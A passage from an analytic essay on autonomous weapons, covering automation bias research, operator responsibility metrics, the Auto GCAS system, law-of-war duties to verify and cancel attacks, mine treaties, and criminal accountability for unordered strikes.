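The Jarrett's burst is the only one of these accidents that clearly happened without a person ordering or approving the shot. This doesn't show that automatic fire is safer, because people are involved in most weapon use and so will be involved in most accidents, and crews tend to reserve automatic modes for situations where few friendly aircraft are nearby. But the accidents do show that a weapon isn't safe just because a person decides when it fires.

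### Why watching is hard

Automation bias, or over-trust in a machine, can produce two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as the people who fired on the Tornado did. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment with 80 students in a simulated cockpit. Half had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and the rest had only the instruments. When the computer failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the computer recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. Missile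 crews may behave differently from students in a simulator, but the experiment isolates the effect of the computer, which an accident inquiry cannot do.

People also become worse at spotting a machine's failures when it behaves consistently. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, asked 40 people to supervise an automated engine monitor in a flight simulator. Among those who also had to steer and manage fuel by hand, participants whose monitor had constant reliability noticed about 33 per cent of its failures, while those whose monitor alternated between high and low reliability noticed about 82 per cent. Participants with no other tasks detected failures very well in both conditions, so boredom alone is a poor explanation for the misses. The busier participants sensibly gave less attention to a machine that seemed dependable.

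More time and training do not necessarily solve the problem. In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six written cases. That is more than twelve minutes per case, far longer than any crew had in the accidents above. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the doctors with unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot establish how well the doctors would have done alone, but it does show that trained doctors did not always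 reject bad advice, even though they were free to.

Supervisors can also lose track of the situation. Someone who waits for an alarm has to work out who is flying where after it sounds, without the knowledge built up by identifying aircraft all day. The general in charge of Army air defence described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also worried about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft after twelve years of training mainly on ballistic missiles.

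Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so he has an interest in the accidents proving him right. But the board's criticism of the crews' training supports him. He thinks longer training with difficult cases would help, but he does not think any training can keep people alert for hours while nothing happens.

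Sometimes even an alert supervisor can do nothing. A stop button, for example, is no help when a system fails to fire. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The Register, citing a congressional watchdog's report, explains that the battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count with limited precision, which added an error of about one ten-millionth of a second per tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to about a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre. The computer therefore looked for the missile in the wrong part of the sky.

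### How much does the operator contribute?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure a person's causal influence on what a human-machine system does, not their legal or moral blame. The measure is based on how uncertain we would still be about the person's action if we already knew the machine's output.

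Let Y be the machine's classification of a target and X the operator's choice to fire or hold. The uncertainty about X is its *entropy*, measured in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is zero if the operator always does the same thing, and one bit if he is equally likely to fire or hold. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about his choice that remains once we know the classification. The operator's causal responsibility is the remaining share:

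Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Suppose a battery tracks 1,000 objects and its computer labels 100 of them hostile. The operator is in the loop because no missile can launch without his approval. He approves firing at 99 of the 100 and never fires at anything else. He fires at 9.9 per cent of all objects, so the uncertainty about whether he fires, H(X), is 0.466 bits. Once the computer's label is known, his choice is certain for the 900 objects labelled harmless and has an uncertainty of 0.081 bits for the 100 labelled hostile, which averages 0.1 × 0.081 = 0.008 bits. His responsibility is 0.008 / 0.466, or about 1.7 per cent. The table compares him with other operators.

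| What the operator does | Share of causal responsibility |
|---|---|
| Approves all 100 hostile labels and nothing else | 0% |
| Approves 99 hostile labels and nothing else | 1.7% |
| Approves 70 hostile labels and nothing else | 24% |
| Ignores the computer and tosses a coin for all 1,000 objects | 100% |

The score measures how independent an operator is from the machine, not how good their judgment is. An operator who tosses a coin gets the highest score and would be a disaster. An expert who checks every label and agrees with it gets the same score as a soldier who approves without looking. An average can also hide the case that matters most. The operator in the second row scores only 1.7 per cent, but saved hundreds of lives if the one launch they refused would have hit an airliner.

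A low score is still a useful warning that should prompt a designer to ask whether the operator agrees with the machine because it is right or because he has no other information. Douer and Meyer argue that broad policies of keeping humans in the loop can mislead, since a person may have a major formal role but very little effect. They acknowledge that their model assumes full knowledge of how the person and the machine perform, and that it ignores time. It would therefore give the same score to a crew with one minute and a crew with one hour, unless someone measured how the deadline changed their choices.

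*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which the model's predictions correlated strongly with how participants behaved and how responsible they felt. The main exception was that people who were bad at the task relied too little on a machine that was much better at it. Automation bias is therefore not universal, and an operator who overrules a good machine can make the results worse.

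### When the machine should take over

The F-16 fighter has a system that overrules its pilot, because a pilot can black out in a hard turn as blood drains from the brain, or lose all sense of which way is up in cloud or darkness. According to figures the US Air Force used to argue for the system, about a quarter of the Air Force's aircraft losses and three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths came from pilots flying working aircraft into the ground.

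The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on F-16s in 2014. It continually predicts the jet's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. It intervenes only at the last moment, after an alert pilot would normally have acted. The pilot can override it and regains control after the recovery.

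In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a turn, and the jet went into a steep dive. The instructor, flying another aircraft, understood the danger but could only radio the student repeatedly to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the dive at more than 600 knots and below 9,000 feet, and the student regained consciousness.

The Air Force and the system's developers credit Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. Both have an interest in reporting a high number, but these rescues are easier to verify than an operator's decision to hold fire, because flight data can show that a jet was seconds from the ground and that the pilot was not pulling up. The system cannot restart a failed engine, and it needs an accurate map and position.

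Recovering an aircraft is easier to automate than choosing a target because the machine can measure nearly everything it needs. A jet's height, speed and direction determine whether it will hit a mountain, regardless of who is flying or what they intend. The mountain stays in place, and no one is trying to disguise it. Engineers can also test the system by flying at real terrain with an alert pilot ready to take over, but no test range can reproduce every civilian and every deception on a battlefield.

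Auto GCAS also does less harm when it intervenes by mistake. If we apply the threshold formula for a drone that has lost its link, C_wrong is usually an interrupted manoeuvre, while C_miss is a dead pilot and a destroyed jet. The formula would therefore justify a pull-up on quite weak evidence. The designers still made the system wait, partly because pilots would switch off one that kept interfering. Waiting adds little risk until the last moment, and by then the prediction of a crash is nearly certain. A Patriot crew facing a possible missile also learns more by waiting, but may lose the chance to intercept it.

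Above all, the machine can almost always make the jet safe by leveling the wings and climbing. A drone that has lost its link may have a roughly similar option, flying home. A ship with a possible missile seconds away has no safe option, because both firing and holding fire can kill people.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes how hard it is to select targets on the ground. As a US Army Ranger leader in Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos approved fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the enemy's position. The shots wounded two of his own men. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he would still leave the decision to a person, because a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. People also get this wrong, as he did, but a machine that took over from him would have had to work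 out who was on that ridge, which is much harder than finding the ground.

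## What does the law of war require when nobody is watching?

The law of war has no general exemption for weapons that find their own targets. Most of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mainly covers wars between states. More than 170 states have joined it, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States has not, but the main rules are also customary law, meaning practices that states accept as binding even without a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and interprets the law of war, says the customary rules apply in civil wars too.

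### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

| Rule | Main articles of Protocol I | What the attacker must do | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51, 52 | Attack only fighters and military objectives | What the target is when the weapon strikes |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Who is nearby, and what the strike will gain |
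| Precautions | 57 | Do everything feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm | Whatever it is practicable to find out |

An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank nearly always meets both conditions, so lawyers call it a military objective *by nature*. A civilian lorry meets them only while an army is using it or intends to use it.

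Proportionality depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect, not on the outcome. Michael Schmitt (2013), an American scholar of the law of war, gives the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths and causes fifteen. The attack complies with the rule if five deaths would not have been excessive.

All these judgments are harder with an off-the-loop weapon. As the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains, the person who activates it does not choose the particular object it will strike, and probably does not know when or where it will do so.

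### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57(2)(b) is the hardest provision to apply to such a weapon. It says an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A pilot steering a drone into a tank may have to turn it away if a bus stops beside the tank, but can't do so if the link to the drone failed ten seconds earlier.

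Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and artillery is lawful. The customary version of the duty requires a party to do everything *feasible* to cancel an attack, and nothing is feasible once a shell has been fired. Existing weapons can also take a long time to reach their targets. *Out of the loop* (2013), by Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, mentions a cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, a distance that would take four hours to fly at 500 miles an hour. But the people who launch a shell or a cruise missile have normally chosen a particular place to hit, whereas a searching drone may find a target that nobody has assessed.

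Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must cancel the attack or who must notice that it should be cancelled. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack*, an outline of the rules, treats cancellation as a general duty, separate from the additional duties of those who plan or decide upon an attack. If a weapon sends back no picture, nothing may become apparent to a person, and a literal reader could conclude that the duty never arises, which would give armies a legal reason not to monitor their attacks.

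The ICRC rejects that conclusion. It argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an attacker from a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that also works on the law of war, similarly advises that attackers cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must account for changes on the ground.

Perhaps the machine could detect the problem itself. Germany has argued that a weapon can lawfully deactivate itself and that a person need not always do it, according to SIPRI (2023), a study based partly on a workshop of legal and military experts. On that view, a drone could comply by detecting the bus and turning away. But this only works for changes that its designers anticipated and its sensors can detect. A camera might detect a bus, but not a family sheltering in the cellar beneath the tank.

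### Is the attack the launch or each engagement?

Under Article 49(1), any act of violence against the enemy is an attack, even in defence. The definition covers a ship's gun firing at a missile but does not settle whether a weapon that makes five strikes in an hour has carried out one attack or five. The US government considers that a single firing may be only part of an attack and that activating a weapon may not be an attack at all. Some participants in SIPRI's workshop replied that "every shot is an attack".

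Whether a series of strikes counts as one attack or several can change the result of a proportionality assessment. Suppose a commander expects a swarm to make ten strikes: nine that each destroy a tank without harming civilians, and one that destroys a supply lorry and kills six civilians. If the whole operation is one attack, the commander weighs the six deaths against the destruction of nine tanks and a lorry, and may find the harm acceptable. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander must weigh the six deaths against the destruction of the lorry alone, and the strike is much harder to defend. The ICRC would let commanders consider strikes together only if they are connected, such as strikes on several radars in the same air-defence system.

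#### The case for the launch

On the launch reading, the person who sends the weapon makes the legally important decision. *Out of the Loop* argues that people still make the judgments the law requires, but make them earlier, when they program the weapon and when a commander orders it into battle. The commander has to understand the weapon's sensors and settings well enough to judge whether it will behave lawfully there. If jamming will prevent later changes, the launch is probably the last chance to exercise judgment.

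Article 57 gives this reading some support because it places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who normally do their work before anyone fires. The reading also fits the law on other weapons, where the test is whether a person acted reasonably on the information available.

Schmitt argues that even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers is not unlawful in itself, because an army could use it where there are no civilians. For example, it could attack tanks in a remote part of the desert, or warships could use it on the high seas, far from shipping routes. He does not claim that every launch made in good faith is lawful. He compares such a weapon with Iraq's inaccurate Scud missiles, which could be lawful against troops in open desert but were unlawful when Iraq fired them at cities. An autonomous weapon designed for use against people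 in towns must be able to distinguish civilians from fighters.

He also thinks critics overlook the duty to choose the least harmful means. If a human-controlled weapon would cause less civilian harm, be at least as likely to succeed and not put its operator at significant risk, the law forbids using the autonomous one. This could rule out many off-the-loop attacks. But the duty is weakest when communications are jammed, which is when armies want these weapons, because jamming makes the human-controlled weapon less likely to succeed. An army that buys few piloted drones will also have fewer alternatives when it attacks.

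*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) also argues that critics misunderstand distinction, define autonomous weapons too broadly, and ignore how armed forces are developing and deploying them. This is a fair reply to critics who assume that every autonomous weapon will roam a city, but it doesn't settle whether a drone actually sent into a city can distinguish civilians from combatants.

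The main objection to the launch reading is that information goes out of date. Schmitt and Thurnher accept this, writing that a decision to use the weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since the last human input. A study of when people use a road may be wrong by the time the drone arrives. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that when a jammed drone operates behind enemy lines, its operators may be unable to find out, even afterwards, what it detected or attacked. The commander may therefore never learn that the assumptions behind the launch were false, and may rely on them again for the next one.

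#### The case for each engagement

The best argument for the engagement reading comes from the duty to verify targets. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) argues that this duty concerns the particular person or object the weapon is about to hit. Someone can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

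Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one assessed. Before launch, an operator can study the area and decide that enemy rocket launchers there are lawful targets. But nobody can confirm that a particular object is one of those launchers until the weapon has found it, so Sari concludes that the operator cannot fully meet the duty to verify when activating the weapon.

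The Protocol's drafting history and later practice support him. A 1958 draft already referred to "the objective, or objectives, to be attacked". Danish and Norwegian military manuals require forces to keep reassessing a target after it is on an approved list. In a case about the siege of Sarajevo, appeals judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal refused to treat attacks as lawful merely because of the kind of zone they took place in. A commander who declares everything in an area hostile therefore still has to establish what the weapon will attack.

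Sari stresses that verification is a duty to make the feasible effort, not to guarantee the right result. Under this reading, it is therefore unclear what duty a person has failed to perform if nobody can do anything after launch, unless the failure was choosing to launch a weapon that made verification impossible. If a human had to confirm every target, the rule would also forbid tank protection systems that fire within milliseconds and drones that search towns. Sari avoids this result by accepting that a machine can do part of the verification, such as matching an object to a stored profile.

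#### The Red Cross's answer

The ICRC combines the two readings. It treats each engagement as a separate attack, but holds that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon. The user must therefore be satisfied at activation that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. The user must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes during that time.

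This seems the most workable of the three positions. It keeps the legal decision with a person who can make it, but does not let that person excuse a bad strike because the operation as a whole was good. It is still a proposal, and the ICRC acknowledges that others disagree. It may also require more certainty than the law requires of people, since a reasonable mistake by a soldier is not always a violation. SIPRI found that states do not expect absolute certainty from users of autonomous weapons, but have not agreed how much uncertainty is acceptable.

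### What pre-set limits can do

A limit on area or time helps because it gives civilians less opportunity to arrive after the last check. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter an area at random, at an average rate of λ per square kilometre per hour. If a weapon searches A square kilometres for t hours, the chance that at least one vehicle enters is

P = 1 − e^(−λ × A × t)

Suppose that an average of one civilian vehicle enters each square kilometre of open country every hundred hours, and reconnaissance has just found the area empty. If a drone searches four square kilometres for half an hour, there is about a 2 per cent chance that a civilian vehicle will enter the area during the search. If it searches for ten hours, the chance rises to 33 per cent. In a town where fifty vehicles an hour enter each square kilometre, the chance is 57 per cent for a one-minute search of one square kilometre,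 even if the streets were empty at launch.

These rates are invented, and a vehicle that enters the area is not necessarily in danger. But the rates show why tight limits can make a large difference in open country and very little in a town, where the type of target matters more. The law does not set a percentage at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

The table applies both readings to three weapons. Its verdicts are judgments about typical cases, not settled law.

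| Weapon | If the attack is the launch | If each engagement is an attack | Limits that help | Choices that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun at sea | Lawful if the crew check for civilian aircraft before using automatic mode | Usually lawful, but the crew should stop a mistaken shot if they have time | High minimum speed, a few minutes of automatic mode, blocked flight paths | Leaving it on all night near an airport |
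| Drone seeking tanks in open ground | Lawful if recent reconnaissance found no civilians nearby | Doubtful unless the drone can check its target and break off | Tanks only, small area, short search, one strike | Searching for hours, or for any vehicle on a road |
| Drone searching a town | Unlawful for most targets | Unlawful without exceptionally reliable recognition of targets and civilians | Distinctive weapons only, no strike with people nearby | Lorries, fuel tanks or people as targets |

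### A ship's gun at sea

The gun is the easiest case because an incoming missile is military by nature and has nobody on board. The legal standard may also be slightly looser at sea. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, notes that Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable" precautions in operations at sea or in the air, while the general standard is "all feasible".

The launch reading mainly requires the crew to choose the right moment and settings. The engagement reading also requires them to watch, because they are still on board and may be able to act. Stopping a mistaken engagement may be feasible if a slow missile leaves them 19 seconds between radar lock and the first shot, but it may not be if a fast missile leaves them six. Using automatic mode against a slow, isolated target when there is time to approve the shot would therefore be harder to justify,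 even if the gun's settings are the same in both cases.

### A drone searching open ground for tanks

A drone that hunts tanks in open country is close to Schmitt's desert example. The tank's legal status is unlikely to change between launch and impact, but its surroundings may. Schmitt would require the attacker to survey the area first with a second drone if that is militarily feasible and would measurably improve identification. The commander could then limit the first drone's search to the surveyed area and to the few minutes before the survey is out of date.

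Under the engagement reading, what the drone can do by itself matters more. Engineers could program it to strike only if its camera detects nothing else within the warhead's blast radius, and to return if it is unsure. A drone that attacks the best match before its battery runs out would be much harder to justify. The number of strikes also matters. If each strike has a 2 per cent chance of hitting an unlawful target, ten independent strikes have an 18 per cent chance of hitting at least one.

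The answer changes if the drone looks for soldiers instead of tanks. Article 41 protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to defend themselves, and a soldier can gain that protection within seconds. To a sensor, someone putting down a rifle may look much like someone picking it up. Even people disagree about what some signals mean. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France consider a white flag a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada consider it a request to negotiate.

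Artillery also kills wounded soldiers, and a lawful bombardment of a trench does not become unlawful because some of the men in it can no longer fight. But the gunners are aiming at the position, while a drone that picks out individuals may select a wounded man as its target. The ICRC thinks that using many such drones could amount to denying quarter (fighting so that there will be no survivors), which Article 40 forbids. If the drones near Bakhmut attacked everything they saw, as Kokhanovskyy claimed, the commander would have needed good grounds for believing that nobody in the area was wounded, surrendering or a civilian, and such grounds are hard to find near a front line.

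### A drone searching a town

Some attacks in a town would be unlawful however the dispute over the word "attack" is resolved. A propane tank at a petrol station, the reported target in Zaporizhzhia, is normally a civilian object. It can become a military objective if it supplies an army, but a program trained to recognise propane tanks cannot determine who buys the gas. Article 52(3) requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian. Lorries raise the same problem, because soldiers and fleeing families may use the same model.

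A mobile missile launcher parked in a square is a better target, since few civilian vehicles look like one, but the attacker still has to consider the people in the surrounding buildings. Schmitt suggests that commanders could set a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target, which would have to be very conservative because a target's value depends on the situation. *Out of the loop* suggests that one civilian would generally be a reasonable limit for an enemy tank during intense fighting. But the same tank may be worth far less if the enemy is retreating.

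Better software would not fully solve this. In 2013 Schmitt and Thurnher doubted that machines would soon be able to judge military advantage well. AI has improved enormously since then, but a drone with no communications link still cannot receive news that a ceasefire began ten minutes ago or that the building beside its target has become a shelter. The safest limit would forbid a strike if anyone could be within the blast radius, but the drone would then rarely fire in most towns.

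A program that keeps learning after launch creates a further problem. ICRC (2026) argues that weapons whose users cannot understand, predict or explain their output may be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful everywhere. Some experts at SIPRI's workshop disagreed, saying that learning could make a weapon more reliable if its developers had tested that ability first. Even so, learning after launch weakens the launch reading, because the commander judged the program as it was at launch, and the program may be applying different criteria by the time the drone strikes.

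### What mine law requires after the user has gone

Lawmakers have dealt with unattended weapons before. A mine's victim sets it off, often long after the person who laid it has left, and the ICRC considers mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. The 1907 Hague Convention VIII, on naval mines that explode on contact, contains several rules about what must happen when control ends:

- An unanchored mine must become harmless within one hour of the person who laid it losing control of it.
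- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses.

The convention therefore required a safe fallback behaviour more than a century ago. It also requires states to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs permit.

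Amended Protocol II, a 1996 agreement on landmines and booby traps, requires at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it, typically when a battery runs out, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days and up to ten may still work after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently and the first fails 10 per cent of the time, the backup can fail no more than 1 per cent of the time to meet the 120-day limit.

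Scattered anti-vehicle mines need similar features only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no failure rates for them. States therefore accepted more risk from these mines than from anti-personnel mines.

Mine law supports parts of both readings. Amended Protocol II applies several of its rules on attacks to the placement of a mine, not to the later explosion, which supports the launch reading. But the states that negotiated it also added requirements for self-destruction, fencing, monitoring and warnings, because circumstances change after the soldier leaves. The ICRC would require a similar combination of self-destruction and backup deactivation in autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise and switch off.

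The analogy is limited because a mine stays in one place, where people can fence or map the danger, whereas a drone can carry it to people who have had no warning. The one-hour rule would allow a drone far too much time, since a mine drifting at one knot travels less than two kilometres in an hour, while a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 72. However, a drone's battery usually runs out within hours, which ends its search, and its sensors can collect far more information than a pressure plate. A flat battery doesn't make a drone's warhead safe, so an unexploded warhead may still injure someone who finds it.

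These treaties are precedents, but they don't govern drones. Supporters of new restrictions can argue that states needed specific limits on mines because the general law was too vague. Opponents can reply that states would not have needed to negotiate a one-hour limit if the general law already prohibited unattended weapons. Both arguments are reasonable, but the second fits the history better because each treaty allowed some of these weapons under certain conditions.

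The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty went further and banned mines set off by a person's presence or contact, while leaving anti-vehicle mines lawful. The ICRC cites it to support stricter rules for autonomous weapons that target people. But that precedent has weakened in Europe. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026, all citing the threat from Russia. Amended Protocol II still binds all five. Any anti-personnel mines they scatter must stay within its limits on failure rates, and those they lay by hand must meet the same limits or stay inside a marked, fenced and monitored area.

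## Who is responsible for a strike nobody ordered?

A strike that kills civilians can leave a state owing compensation, a soldier facing prison and a manufacturer facing a lawsuit. Each outcome requires different proof.

The state's responsibility is the easiest to establish. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do in a war, and liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". The state is responsible regardless of which soldier launched the weapon or what he was thinking. But someone still has to show that the attack broke a rule and find a court with jurisdiction over the state.

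A manufacturer's liability is normally a matter for national courts, where victims can sue over a careless design.

The International Criminal Court can try only individuals, so neither Russia nor a drone company could be a defendant there. The court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, does not affect the responsibility of states under international law.

### What the accused must have known

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a crime normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if he means to cause it, or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A soldier who launches a drone into a town meets this standard if he wants to kill civilians or is practically certain that the drone will kill them. If he thinks only that it might kill some and launches it anyway, his recklessness is probably not enough. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms,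 Automation and Accountability* (2025), the International Criminal Court confirmed this strict reading in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. Article 22 also requires judges to interpret crimes narrowly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, so they have little room to broaden the definitions to cover new weapons.

People who use off-the-loop weapons will more often kill civilians recklessly than intentionally, since they know that the weapon sometimes makes mistakes but not when. Bo (2022) points out in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Protocol I covers crimes committed "wilfully", which lawyers have interpreted to include recklessness. A national court that applied the Protocol might therefore convict a soldier whom the International Criminal Court would acquit. Bo also notes that neither Protocol I nor the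 Court's statute has a separate crime of attacking without distinguishing civilians from soldiers, which is the violation these weapons seem most likely to cause. Judges have sometimes treated such attacks as attacks on civilians, but it is hard to show that someone who failed to aim properly meant to hit civilians.

Commanders face a lower standard for crimes by the forces under them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander responsible if he should have known that his forces were committing crimes, or were about to, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But it applies only if those forces committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one because it has no guilty mind. Rethinking SLIC, a website on international criminal law, also raises this problem. If the soldier who launched the drone was merely reckless, he may have committed no crime under the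 statute either, and his commander would then not be responsible under Article 28.

### The petrol station as a test case

Three people were killed at Zaporizhzhia, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks, "Who intended those deaths?" Probably nobody did, because the drone hit a wall before it reached its target.

But a prosecutor might not have to prove that anyone intended the deaths. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against a civilian object, whether or not the attack succeeds. If the operators deliberately sent the drone to a petrol station they knew was civilian, they may have committed that crime before the drone hit the wall. The International Criminal Court could hear such a case because Ukraine is a member, even though Russia is not.

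The table sets out what a prosecutor would have to prove, assuming that Ukraine's account of the drone is right.

| Person | What the prosecutor must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever launched the drone | He knew that it was going to a petrol station, and that the station was civilian | He may have received only a set of coordinates |
| Whoever chose propane tanks as the target category | He knew that crews would use the software against civilian sites | The same software could attack an army's fuel store |
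| The software developer | He helped in order to make the crime easier, or knowingly contributed to a group's plan to commit it | Software that recognises objects has many uses |
| The commander | He ordered the attack, or should have known about his subordinates' crime and failed to act | If he gave no order, a subordinate must have committed a crime |

The terrain images and code that Ukrainian experts found on the drone's computer could help with the first two cases, as evidence of where the drone was going and what it was looking for. They would not identify the person who launched it or show whether he believed the station supplied the army. The law of war requires attackers to presume that such a place is civilian when in doubt, but at a criminal trial the accused gets the benefit of the doubt.

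The case against a developer depends heavily on what he knew. It is much stronger against an engineer who trained the software on pictures of Ukrainian petrol stations, after hearing how the army would use it, than against one who wrote a general program for recognising objects. The case against Nvidia is weaker still, because selling a general-purpose computer is not evidence that the company wanted to help bomb a petrol station. Nvidia does not sell the drone's computer in Russia, although buyers can get it through resale markets, as Ruberry reports.

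Nobody could be guilty of failing to stop this drone, because it had no antenna. Bo explains that criminal responsibility for an omission depends on whether the person was able to act. If an army gives a drone a stop button, a court might therefore blame the supervisor for not pressing it, and the army can avoid that risk by leaving the button out. The law should not reward that choice, and one way to avoid doing so is to prosecute the decision to launch a weapon that cannot be stopped.

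### Sparrow's argument and the reply to it

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the *responsibility gap* in his 2007 article "Killer Robots". He argues that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly answer for the people it kills. He then asks who could answer for a killing that a highly autonomous machine chose to carry out:

- The programmer may have warned the army that the machine would sometimes choose badly, and cannot control what it learns later.
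- The commander cannot predict or control the machine's choices, so it would be unfair to blame him for them.
- The machine made the choice, but we cannot meaningfully punish something that cannot suffer.

Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use such a weapon.

The usual reply is that whoever activates a weapon is responsible for the foreseeable results. A man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is responsible for the bites, even though the dog chooses whom to bite. *Warfare* suggests that it may make more sense to blame the person who decided to use an autonomous weapon than the weapon itself. The reply works well for the petrol station, because a drone that flies to the place its operators chose and looks for the objects its developers trained it to find isn't making the kind of unpredictable choice Sparrow had in mind.

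The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller adds that human soldiers also kill civilians by mistake without committing a crime. In his view, autonomous weapons create a problem only if they widen this accountability gap. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees that the gap already exists but denies that we have to tolerate it. She thinks the comparison between human and machine mistakes is misleading, because programmers, people who label data, and operators all shape what a weapon does. Their involvement is a good reason to investigate more people than the one who launched the drone. But when many people share control, each may know too little to be convicted.

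#### Where the reply stops working

A result can be foreseeable without being nearly certain. The dog's owner may have to pay damages because he should have foreseen a bite, but under Article 30 a court must decide whether the accused was aware that the result *would* occur. The reply is therefore a better answer to Sparrow's moral claim than to the problem of getting a conviction.

Suppose fifty crews each launch ten drones, and each drone has a 2 per cent chance of hitting a civilian target by mistake. Each crew faces an 18 per cent chance of at least one such strike, while the general who ordered all 500 launches should expect about ten mistaken strikes. He is almost certain that civilians will die, but this alone would not prove that he directed an attack against them. Every general who orders a long artillery bombardment also knows that some shells will go astray. He might be guilty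 of launching attacks that he knew would cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but whether ten mistakes are excessive depends on what the other 490 drones achieved, and on whether the court treats the launches as one attack.

The reply is also harder to apply when no one person knows all the relevant facts. A soldier may know the coordinates but not what the software targets, while an engineer knows that it targets propane tanks but not where the army will send it. Each could honestly say that he did not foresee an attack on a petrol station. A prosecutor would have to find someone who knew both facts, or show that the two were working to a common plan.

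A weapon may also do something that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. For example, it may have learned from its training pictures to treat the water tank on a school roof as a propane tank, without any test revealing this. The reply covers only foreseeable results. We could still blame the commander for using a weapon whose behaviour he didn't understand, but his fault would usually be recklessness or carelessness. According to the Asser Institute's *New publication*, a summary of a 2021 article by Bo, even a law that punished recklessness would often fail to cover the people using these weapons, because automation changes what they perceive and understand when they act.

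### Suing over the Vincennes

The families of people killed on Iran Air flight 655 sued the United States for negligence by the crew of USS Vincennes, and the makers of the ship's Aegis system for design defects. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them on both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

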